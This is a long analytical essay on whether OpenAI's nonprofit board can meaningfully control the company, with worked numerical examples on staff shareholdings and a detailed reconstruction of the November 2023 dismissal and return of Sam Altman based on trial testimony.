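The board has the same legal power in every row, but it can use that power well when employees hold less than $2 million each and makes things worse when they hold more.

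Staff shareholdings can also raise the break-even share, because the people who stay still own shares and may press the new chief executive for growth as they pressed the old one. If that cut G from 10 points to 5, the board would need 20/25, or 80%, of the staff to stay. It would then lose by dismissing the chief executive once employees held more than $1.2 million each.

In practice the fall in the share price would depend on how many people left. Suppose the price fell by 1% for every 1% of staff who left. If employees held $4 million in shares each and expected 10% of their colleagues to leave, each would face a loss of $0.4 million, enough to make 13% of them want to leave. Once they expected 13% to leave, 18% would want to, and this would continue until nobody remained. If they held $2 million each, the share wanting to leave would instead shrink from 10% to 7% to 4%. The tipping point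 is $3 million, above which even people who would rather stay may leave because they expect others to.

Gadinis notes that in November 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. They made up far more than a third of the company. A commentary from the business school IMD concluded at the time that the board had apparently wanted to slow AI development but had probably achieved the opposite, and that people worried about safety were now struggling to be taken seriously. The episode fits the argument that staff and rivals decide, though perhaps less well than it seems to. Threatening to leave is much easier than leaving, so nobody knows how many would have gone. The board's aim is also in doubt, because Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI during the dispute, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.

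The example also leaves out that a failed dismissal can show outsiders how little power a board has. An observer quoted in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* said that if OpenAI's board was powerless, exposing this was probably a good thing. Lawmakers who had been counting on the board would at least learn that they could not rely on it.

### Building leverage in advance

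Supporters of nonprofit control can reply that a board has years in which to change these numbers before it needs to dismiss anyone.

One way is to have a successor in place whom the staff trust. If this limited the fall in the share price to a quarter, the board in the example would gain by acting whenever employees held less than $4 million each, twice the earlier limit. Publishing good reasons would help too. Suppose the reasons persuaded every employee to give up another $1 million to stay. If each held $4 million in shares, two-thirds would then stay instead of one-third, and the board would break even. But the board must have its reasons ready on the first day, before staff make up their minds, and a board worried about lawsuits or confidential sources may find this hard.

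A nonprofit with its own money could compensate staff if their shares lost value. If 1,000 employees each held $4 million in shares and the price halved, covering their losses would cost $2 billion. The OpenAI Foundation has far more than that on paper, but its stake in OpenAI would lose value just when it needed the money, so it would have to sell shares well beforehand.

Contracts could guarantee computing power whoever the chief executive was, so that a supplier could not use it to force the board's decisions. They could not stop staff from leaving for a rival, because California law voids most non-compete agreements. Long contracts also make it harder for a board to go slowly, because a company that has committed to buying huge amounts of computing needs revenue to pay for it.

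A company could also change what it pays people for. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers giving staff more shares if the company meets safety targets and fewer if it doesn't. Somebody has to set and measure those targets, and the chapter cites research that found companies choose environmental and social goals that their executives nearly always meet. Another objection is that shares typically vest after about three years while the danger might be decades away, though this is weaker now that some researchers expect the danger much sooner.

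Alternatively, the company could borrow money to pay staff and suppliers in cash. Legal scholars have proposed bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and low-interest debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Both would make drifting from the mission expensive for existing shareholders. But frontier AI costs so much that it would be hard to find enough investors willing to accept such terms.

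All of these preparations are hard for a board to secure because the chief executive usually negotiates the contracts, knows the possible successors and can guess what the preparations are for. A board is most likely to succeed when the company is new, or when the chief executive needs its consent for something else, such as a restructuring.

### Rivals

A board that kept its staff and its funding would still have competitors. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, described this problem in a November 2026 interview, speaking as a private citizen. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said developers should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligent model, and the developers could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going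 wrong. According to thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano also said that developers' risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice such trouble and respond.

If Christiano is right, the power to halt releases may achieve little by the time directors want to use it. But he proposes that a company give up progress for security now, and a board that owes investors nothing should find that easier than most boards would. When a board acts may therefore matter more than how much formal power it has.

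### What the law would have to do

Some people conclude from this that only outside law can work. Others think nonprofit control can work, but only if the law supports it. Anyone who holds the first view should spend little effort on OpenAI's bylaws.

Tallarita wants legal controls on AI like those on nuclear proliferation, though he thinks good corporate governance can help in the meantime. Company law deals with unforeseen events by giving someone the right to decide what to do. He argues that this right is useless if an AI has become uncontrollable, because by then it would be too late for a board to "pull the plug" (Hinks, 2023, *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'*). A government could not switch off such an AI either, but law can bind every developer beforehand, including the rival that staff would otherwise leave for.

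Tyler Whitmer, a former litigator, thinks that law and nonprofit control depend on each other. He said in *Emergency pod*, a 2025 interview, that the board, the attorneys general and public advocates still had work to do.

The worked example suggests that the right conclusion depends on how strictly the law regulates developers. If a law held every developer to a minimum standard, a complete walkout might lower the chance of a good outcome to 55% instead of 40%. L would then fall from 20 points to 5, and the nonprofit would be stronger because its board would need only a third of the staff to stay. But if the law were so strict that a careless chief executive could do no harm, G would be zero and the board would gain nothing by dismissing anyone.

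The White House appears to want neither kind of law. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers shows why this is dangerous. AI companies can use their money to influence legislation as well as to attract staff. The industry spent money in the 2026 midterm elections trying to defeat candidates who talked about regulating AI, although Toner said the day after the vote that this had not worked very well.

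## The case that nonprofit control makes decisions worse

Two groups of critics who agree on little else think nonprofit control does damage. Business commentators complain that a nonprofit board can wreck a good company because its members lose nothing if the company fails. Critics of the AI industry complain that OpenAI gained talent and trust through its nonprofit status, then used them to start a commercial race.

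### Directors with nothing to lose

Three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the technology analyst Ben Thompson published *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* on Stratechery. He called it a myth that anything but a for-profit corporation is the right way to organise a company. In his view, having to make money and answer to shareholders holds people's "more messianic impulses in check". Even before the dismissal, Thompson had worried that Altman owned no shares in OpenAI.

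Nobody outside OpenAI's nonprofit could vote its directors out. The finance columnist Matt Levine, quoted in Willison (2023), imagined the nonprofit paying investors their capped return and sending them away. The investors would protest but have no legal recourse.

Thompson also thought the structure made OpenAI an unstable business partner. Microsoft had built OpenAI's technology into Windows and Office and was building infrastructure for it, yet directors with no duty to Microsoft could disrupt this work in an afternoon. He expected much of OpenAI's staff to follow Altman to Microsoft.

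But people with money at stake misjudge things too. Microsoft had billions at stake and still tied its products to OpenAI, a reliance Thompson thought absurd in hindsight. His own forecasts that weekend also did badly. Altman returned to OpenAI within days, and investors valued the company at $852 billion by May 2026. Thompson thought Anthropic's future as an independent company looked "increasingly tenuous", but Anthropic has since gone public at about $2 trillion. These errors don't refute his theory, but they suggest that nobody, including the directors, could foresee many of the dismissal's effects.

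The complaint about lost value also holds only if protecting value was the board's job. Thompson conceded that it wasn't, and that the directors may have had good cause. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* argued at the time that most people will only ever care what OpenAI built and how it released it, not how much it was worth.

The charge of incompetence is harder to answer. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the former director Helen Toner testified that the board removed Altman over a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Those are serious grounds, but Altman testified that the directors asked him to come back the next morning (Daily Journal, *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony*, 2026). If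 so, they had not prepared for the most predictable consequences of removing him. A board elected by investors would probably have included somebody who had replaced a chief executive before.

A board that answers to nobody outside can also come to depend on the person it supervises. Altman agreed to return only if the old board left and a new one took over that was "stable" and "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He now sits on the nonprofit's board. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he would ever fire himself, Altman replied that he had no current plans to. Shareholders with votes might have filled the gap that the old directors left, but at OpenAI the chief executive could set conditions.

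### Whether a nonprofit can raise enough money

OpenAI's leaders argue that a nonprofit cannot fund frontier AI. OpenAI (2024) reported receiving $137 million in cash donations, along with at least $100 million in computing credits and discounts from Microsoft and Google. In 2019 its leaders estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion, more than 70 times the cash they had received.

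Altman repeated the argument in court in May 2026, testifying that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Musk's lawyer objected that Stanford University had raised $3 billion from donors. Altman answered that he could not have got $200 billion, roughly the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake, into a nonprofit through philanthropy. Donations would surely not have been enough, since even Stanford's total is less than a third of the 2019 estimate.

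This justifies having a for-profit subsidiary, but it is not an argument against nonprofit control of it. Microsoft invested $13 billion while the nonprofit had full control.

By December 2024 OpenAI was arguing instead that investors at the new scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", and that its board could not directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, testified that SoftBank and Thrive Capital had made a restructuring a condition of their investments, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. Yet in September 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control and that the new structure would still let the company raise the capital it needed. Investors apparently cared more about the caps on their profits than about who appointed the directors.

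Nonprofit control could still make capital more expensive. Suppose OpenAI wants to raise $40 billion. At a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money, it must sell 4.7% of the company. If nonprofit control led investors to value OpenAI 20% lower, it would have to sell 5.9%. Existing shareholders would resent the extra dilution, but OpenAI would still get its $40 billion. Control would threaten the mission only if investors refused to invest at any price and the mission required OpenAI to be at the frontier. The Charter's stop-and-assist commitment suggests that the mission might not always require this.

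### Early release as a safety measure

Directors who gain nothing from sales may be too ready to delay releases. That would do harm if OpenAI is right that releasing models early, in small steps, makes AI safer. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) argued that people and institutions adapt better to a series of gradually stronger systems than to one sudden leap, and that developers learn from each release. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) argued that, if progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

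An example with invented numbers shows when this is true. Suppose a developer's models improve by one unit every quarter, whether or not it releases them. Suppose also that the harm from a release equals the square of the jump in capability since the previous release, because large jumps are disproportionately hard to handle. Four quarterly releases cause 4 × 1² = 4 units of harm over the year. One release at the end of the year causes 4² = 16, so a cautious board that insisted on waiting would quadruple the harm.

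But successful releases also attract money and competitors. If quarterly releases make the whole field progress *m* times as fast, each jump is *m* units and the year's harm is 4*m*². Once *m* exceeds 2, releasing gradually does more harm that year than waiting. The faster field also ends the year with more capable models, which is good or bad depending on whether safety research has kept up. In its 2023 essay, OpenAI listed the acceleration of an unsafe race among the things that could make it change its plans. People who study AI safety still disagree about whether ChatGPT's release in 2022 accelerated such a race, and OpenAI calls that release a "Rorschach test" for the field.

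The example also assumes that the developer keeps improving its models while it waits. If the board pauses development too, no unreleased improvements build up, and the eventual release would be no more of a shock than an earlier one. So the argument counts against holding back finished models while training better ones, but not against delay in general.

Delay and gradual release can be the same policy. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 and released the model in stages over the year, starting with the smallest version. OpenAI now describes that caution as "outsized", and Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025). More recently, OpenAI wrote in *Our principles* that society needs time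 to understand and integrate each new level of capability, which is also a reason not to release the next one too soon.

The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that OpenAI's belief in gradual release fits well with its commercial strategy. The belief may still be correct, but somebody has to decide when it no longer is, and a director who earns nothing from the next release is better placed to do this than one who profits from it. The 2023 essay presented the nonprofit's power to override for-profit interests as a safeguard that would work alongside early release.

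### A mission that recruited for a race

The journalist Karen Hao thinks OpenAI's mission made it go faster. Her book *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on about 300 interviews, including interviews with 90 current and former OpenAI employees. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she says that Google already employed much of the best research talent when Altman was planning OpenAI. He could not outspend Google, so he chose a nonprofit with a compelling mission to attract researchers and public goodwill.

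In Hao's account, as summarised in de Haro's *How AI Companies Became Empires*, OpenAI had attracted researchers but was then short of cash, so it created the for-profit arm to raise money. Hao told Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that DeepMind had also wanted to build AGI but had not treated it as a race that required enormous scale. OpenAI presented itself as the good alternative to Google and used this to justify growing aggressively to stay ahead. Google, Meta and newer companies such as Anthropic then joined the race.

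Thompson, who wants AI companies to be ordinary businesses, had noticed the same thing when OpenAI launched, writing that its mission "may help idealist researchers sleep better at night".

Hao also thinks that a noble mission makes it easier to excuse harm. She describes Kenyan contractors who earned about $2 an hour reading and classifying violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could filter it out of its products. The work badly damaged some of them. When she reported on it, she says, the company replied that the work was necessary for its mission of benefiting humanity. That mission is so broad that it can be used to justify almost any harm to particular people.

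Altman did not speak to Hao for the book, so her account of his motives relies on other people and on his earlier writing. By 2017 the founders, including Musk, had already decided that they needed a for-profit company to attract top talent and money, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

The same people might have raced whatever OpenAI's legal form. Musk repeatedly tried to have Tesla absorb OpenAI, and a laboratory inside Tesla would hardly have been slower or less competitive. Hao's argument therefore depends on whether someone else would have bet on very large models at about the same time. Her interviews are good evidence of how OpenAI recruited people, but they cannot show what its rivals would have done if it had never existed.

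### Open Philanthropy's grant

Donors worried about AI risk helped pay for OpenAI's early growth. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains why the grantmaker recommended giving $30 million over three years, equal to more than a fifth of all the cash OpenAI says it raised in donations. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

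OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this partnership in response. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, not from what OpenAI did with the money. Its staff reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk, so early influence there was worth having. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment and future policy problems.

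Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy's grant mainly gave OpenAI credibility. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A funder known for taking AI risk seriously was vouching for OpenAI while it advanced the technology, which could reassure recruits and other donors regardless of what Karnofsky achieved on the board.

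Critics also argue that the grant sped OpenAI up. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have existed anyway and, with less money, would have gone to investors sooner. If so, the grant prolonged the time OpenAI went without investors. Critics answer that OpenAI would not have given up a board seat if it could have raised the money as easily elsewhere, although start-ups often welcome large early backers onto their boards.

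Little is public about what Karnofsky's seat changed, so outsiders cannot weigh its benefits against the credibility it lent OpenAI. The price was low by later standards, since Microsoft invested $13 billion and never got a vote on the board. But Karnofsky was close to people he would be overseeing. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he lived with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who also advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. An investor's representative might have similar friendships, but would lose money by being too lenient.

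### What the critics would have instead

Thompson's answer is ordinary shareholder control. Shareholders have good reason to notice when managers waste money, and they can replace managers who do. But they can lose only what they invested, while an AI catastrophe would also hurt people who own no shares. Investors may therefore accept risks that the public would reject, even if they judge those risks perfectly.

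Founder control gives the decision to someone who understands the technology and has a fortune at stake. It was a real option for OpenAI in 2017, when Musk wanted a majority of the shares in any for-profit arm. Altman testified that when the other founders asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children. Altman objected that no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions. Anthropic's co-founders now hold most of its votes, so outside shareholders could not easily correct them either.

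Other critics would give government more power. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, thinks it is a mistake to leave OpenAI's structure to the attorneys general of two states, who may lack the resources to supervise the company and may interpret the law differently. He proposes a federal charter for frontier developers, with a single authority such as Congress approving each developer's structure. Licensing each model would go further, because it would cover releases as well as who sits on the board.

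The US government already influences releases without such a law. In July 2026 Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with senior officials before releasing GPT-5.6 widely (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026). He did not say what they were, so the public cannot tell whether the talks made the model safer. Thompson's objection also applies to officials, who have no more money at stake than nonprofit directors do. But voters can replace a government, unlike a nonprofit's board. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) say they want an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary.

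### Telling harm from no effect

Critics often accuse OpenAI's board of being both powerless and destructive, as Thompson did in a single article. Both charges can be true if a board is strong enough to start a fight but too weak to win it. Evidence of this would be a company that became less careful after such a fight, for instance because its most cautious staff had left or its new directors were more compliant.

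Other harms could occur only if the board could enforce its decisions. The business critics would have a much stronger case if directors held back a model against management's advice and customers moved to a less safe one, or if a long delay ended in a release that caught everybody unprepared. The best evidence on the capital objection would be investors' offers to the same company with and without nonprofit control. If the offers were the same, the objection would fail.

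Hao's argument holds even if the board has no power, as long as people believe it does. On her view, a nonprofit that restrains nobody but still reassures recruits, donors and lawmakers is worse than no nonprofit, so proof that OpenAI's board is weak would strengthen her case. Former employees claim that some recruits turned down Google or Anthropic because of OpenAI's nonprofit control, which is evidence for her view and against the view that structure changes nothing. That evidence would be stronger if those recruits would otherwise have joined slower or more careful employers. If they would have done the same work at the same pace elsewhere, OpenAI's nonprofit status did little to speed up the race.

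## Whether a nonprofit board can overrule its chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Wednesday, Altman had his job back and three of the four had agreed to leave the board. No other nonprofit board has tried to remove the head of a frontier AI developer, so people debating nonprofit control often cite this case.

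Early accounts relied heavily on unnamed sources. The main participants have since testified under oath, in depositions and at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. None of them is a neutral witness. Altman and the directors who voted to remove him have an interest in defending their conduct. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and chief scientist who voted with three outside directors, still owns a large stake in OpenAI. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, now runs a competitor. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide who was telling the truth about 2023.

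### How four directors became a majority

Three of the board's nine members left in 2023: the investor Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's companies. Zilis stepped down after Musk launched xAI, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). The remaining six could not agree on replacements. They were Altman, Sutskever, the chairman Greg Brockman, and three people who neither worked for OpenAI nor owned shares in it: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University.

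OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director in writing, without a meeting or advance notice. This took five votes before the board shrank and four afterward, and Sutskever and the three outside directors had exactly four. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman.

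The majority could easily have disappeared. In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published a paper that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He and Altman discussed whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point Sutskever supported the idea. If an ally of Altman had taken her seat, the board would have split three to three. The nonprofit always had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive, but Sutskever thought it could use that power only because several people happened to leave.

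### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever told the three outside directors what he thought of Altman, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He used a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

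At the trial Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His deposition makes the work sound less thorough. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo repeated a claim about Altman's previous job that Murati had heard from another executive, and Sutskever never checked it with that executive. It also named several people who could confirm particular events, but he had not spoken to them and could not recall the directors discussing whether to. He told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

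The memo relied so heavily on Murati that the directors' case depended on her willingness to support it in public. That reliance does not make the memo wrong, and Murati repeated its central complaint under oath in 2026, testifying that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

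### Five days

On the Friday, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired. In a one-sentence public explanation, the board said it had concluded after a review that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job (OpenAI, 2023). The directors made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. Brockman resigned within hours, and several senior researchers followed.

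The directors would not give examples. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed the board for a fuller justification. She thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Toner, however, said in testimony quoted in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, that Murati was watching to see which side would prevail without realising that she was the one who would decide it.

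OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

Over the same weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed it. He recalled a call on which Dario and Daniela Amodei expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but said the other directors were more supportive, Toner most of all. OpenAI's leaders had allowed for such a merger in 2019. A board elected by investors would have found it very hard to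 consider one seriously.

The merger talks also illustrate the risk of directors who answer to nobody. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out at the deposition that Toner had worked with Open Philanthropy, whose former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky had invited Toner to take over his seat on OpenAI's board. Staff who learned of the talks could reasonably have wondered whether Toner wanted to help a rival, though none of this shows that she did.

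By Sunday Murati was trying to bring Altman back, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch. Shear soon threatened to resign as well unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and Brockman, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow them. Nadella testified in 2026 that he had not demanded Altman's return. He explained that Microsoft had asked the board for clarity while preparing to hire OpenAI's staff if necessary (Wang, 2026, in a later instalment of the trial updates).

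On Monday 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Murati signed first, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a retelling of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. Sutskever also signed, and apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal. He testified that he had been trying to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reports.

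The staff also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. It went ahead after he returned.

The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the economist Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined, with Taylor as chair. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In messages to the company, Altman and Taylor promised an independent review of what had happened, and Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer.

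The outgoing directors won two concessions in return for leaving. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct. But Altman rejoined the board less than four months later.

### What the directors say they were not told

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had not known in advance and had learned of the launch from Twitter. Zilis, who was still a director at the time, testified on 6 May 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her testimony alone might be weak evidence, but Toner had made the same complaint two years earlier.

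At the trial on 12 May 2026, Altman responded to the directors' complaints in general, saying that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". That is plausible for ChatGPT, which put a chat window on a type of model that OpenAI already sold to developers. Staff may not have thought of it as a decision for the board. If so, the directors' problem was instead that nobody had settled which releases they needed to hear about.

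Toner also said in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. When Musk's lawyer challenged him about his outside investments, Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stepped aside from decisions where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice. He seems to have done so in at least one case, when OpenAI considered a large deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he and Brockman had stakes. Zilis testified that both disclosed their interests and did not vote, though she found the deal "super out of left field". Altman's disclosure of his Helion stake is not evidence that he disclosed his ownership of the fund, and he and Toner contradict each other about the fund.

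The complaint closest to AI safety concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of OpenAI's main model that the company announced in November 2023. An internal safety board was meant to review new models before release. In a recorded deposition played to the jury on 6 May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model to skip this review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. When Musk's lawyer listed Murati among the witnesses who had accused Altman of misleading them, Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree.

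Murati's testimony covers what Altman told an executive but does not establish whether the model went without a review. Sutskever's memo had a section on the matter, but he admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had believed Murati and never asked the lawyer concerned. At the trial, David Schizer, a nonprofit expert paid by Musk's side, said in answer to a hypothetical question that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and lying about it, even if the model proved safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

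Press reports describe an earlier lapse, in which Microsoft tested GPT-4 with users in India before the safety board had approved it. If the reports are right, a partner could bypass OpenAI's safety process, just as its chief executive could. The evidence for this claim is weaker than for the one about GPT-4 Turbo, which a senior executive testified to under oath. Altman's general denial that he deceived the directors also applies to this claim.

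### Safety or trust

One popular explanation is that the board dismissed Altman to stop something dangerous. Within days, reports linked the dismissal to Q*, a secretive research project on mathematical reasoning. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, thought it was mostly a personal quarrel. In an email to colleagues on the Sunday, published in *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026), he wrote that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". Scott was guessing from outside, and his explanation doesn't account for the three directors who supplied most of the votes.

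The law firm WilmerHale carried out the promised review, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, attributes the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board rather than to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. WilmerHale found that the old board had explained its reasons accurately in public and had acted within its discretion, but also that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

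That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it does not trust, and the facts rarely make a dismissal compulsory. The finding on safety deserves more weight, but outsiders cannot check it because OpenAI did not publish the investigation report (OODA Loop, 2024). Taylor and Summers chose the firm and oversaw the review. Both had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so a harsh verdict on him would have been awkward for them. Sutskever, asked under oath, said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

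The testimony mostly supports WilmerHale's finding that the board gave its full reason for removing Altman. Toner told the jury that there was "no one single cause", only a pattern of behaviour. Murati said her concern was how Altman dealt with people, and the headings that lawyers read aloud from Sutskever's memo concern lying, retaliation and playing colleagues off against each other. Altman, however, testified that he doubted the board had given its full reason, according to the Daily Journal.

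McCauley's testimony shows why trust and safety are hard to separate here. She said that OpenAI's structure could resist investor pressure only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She worried that the board was not exercising meaningful oversight of the business just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Toner had likewise complained in 2024 that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. So the directors had concluded that they might not find out in time if they ever needed to stop or delay a model, although they were not trying to stop or delay a particular one.

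An investor's representative can be misled too, but big investors usually negotiate for regular accounts and reports, and can refuse to provide more money until they get them. OpenAI's outside directors worked part-time and had no comparable leverage. If they did learn about ChatGPT from Twitter, their oversight was already failing a year before the dismissal.

### What the episode tests

The nonprofit's legal power worked as its designers intended. Four directors dismissed Altman, and neither he nor any investor had a legal way to stop them. None of the four stood to gain from the vote, and Sutskever stood to lose a great deal. Altman told the jury that he had at first accepted the decision.

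The board's practical power over its chief executive lasted less than a week, and it failed to make his removal stick. This counts against the view that formal control is enough, but counts less against the narrower view that a nonprofit board can delay a dangerous release, because the directors never tried to delay one. Staff who would resign to keep a popular chief executive might not resign over a three-month delay to one model.

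The episode also bears on whether a board's failed attempt to overrule its chief executive leaves a company less careful. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified on 7 May 2026 that she had worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied the risks of AGI, at the end of 2024, and also disbanded the team working on keeping very capable AI under human control. Campbell then left. Murati testified that Altman kept managing as he had before, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*.

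This is limited evidence of harm. Campbell had seen OpenAI shift from research towards products over several years, so the change probably began before the dismissal and might have continued without it. The new board also adopted some measures that the old one could have used. In March 2024 it strengthened OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, which should make it easier for directors to hear bad news from someone other than the chief executive.

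### Why the directors lost

Some people blame the board's failure on OpenAI's structure. A board elected by investors would normally know that the owners agreed before it dismissed a chief executive, and could promise staff that funding would continue. OpenAI's nonprofit had no owners, and several of the company's investors were working for Altman's return. If this explanation is right, a better-prepared board would need a powerful ally before it acted. Microsoft was the obvious candidate, but a board that needs Microsoft's permission lacks the independence from investors that the structure was designed to provide. The state attorneys general would have been a better choice because they gain nothing when OpenAI's value rises, although they could not have kept its servers running.

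Others blame the execution, and there is plenty of evidence for this view. WilmerHale found that the directors acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

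The directors had a reason for secrecy before they fired Altman. Sutskever believed Altman could end their discussions if he learned of them, and if so, they could not interview dozens of witnesses first. That reason no longer applied once they had removed him on the Friday afternoon, but they still told the staff nothing beyond the first announcement. Even Shear, whom they had chosen as chief executive, threatened to quit over the lack of evidence. The directors may have feared a lawsuit or wanted to protect Murati, whose screenshots filled the memo.

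A board that accepts this explanation might suspend its chief executive instead of dismissing them, and hire outside lawyers the same day. Staff would then be waiting for the result of an inquiry instead of reacting to an unexplained decision. WilmerHale's review of the 2023 dismissal took about three months, a long time to run a company under a temporary leader, and found that removal was not required. A board has to be willing to accept that finding. It should also make sure beforehand that the temporary leader supports the suspension, because the directors in 2023 went through two interim chiefs in five days.

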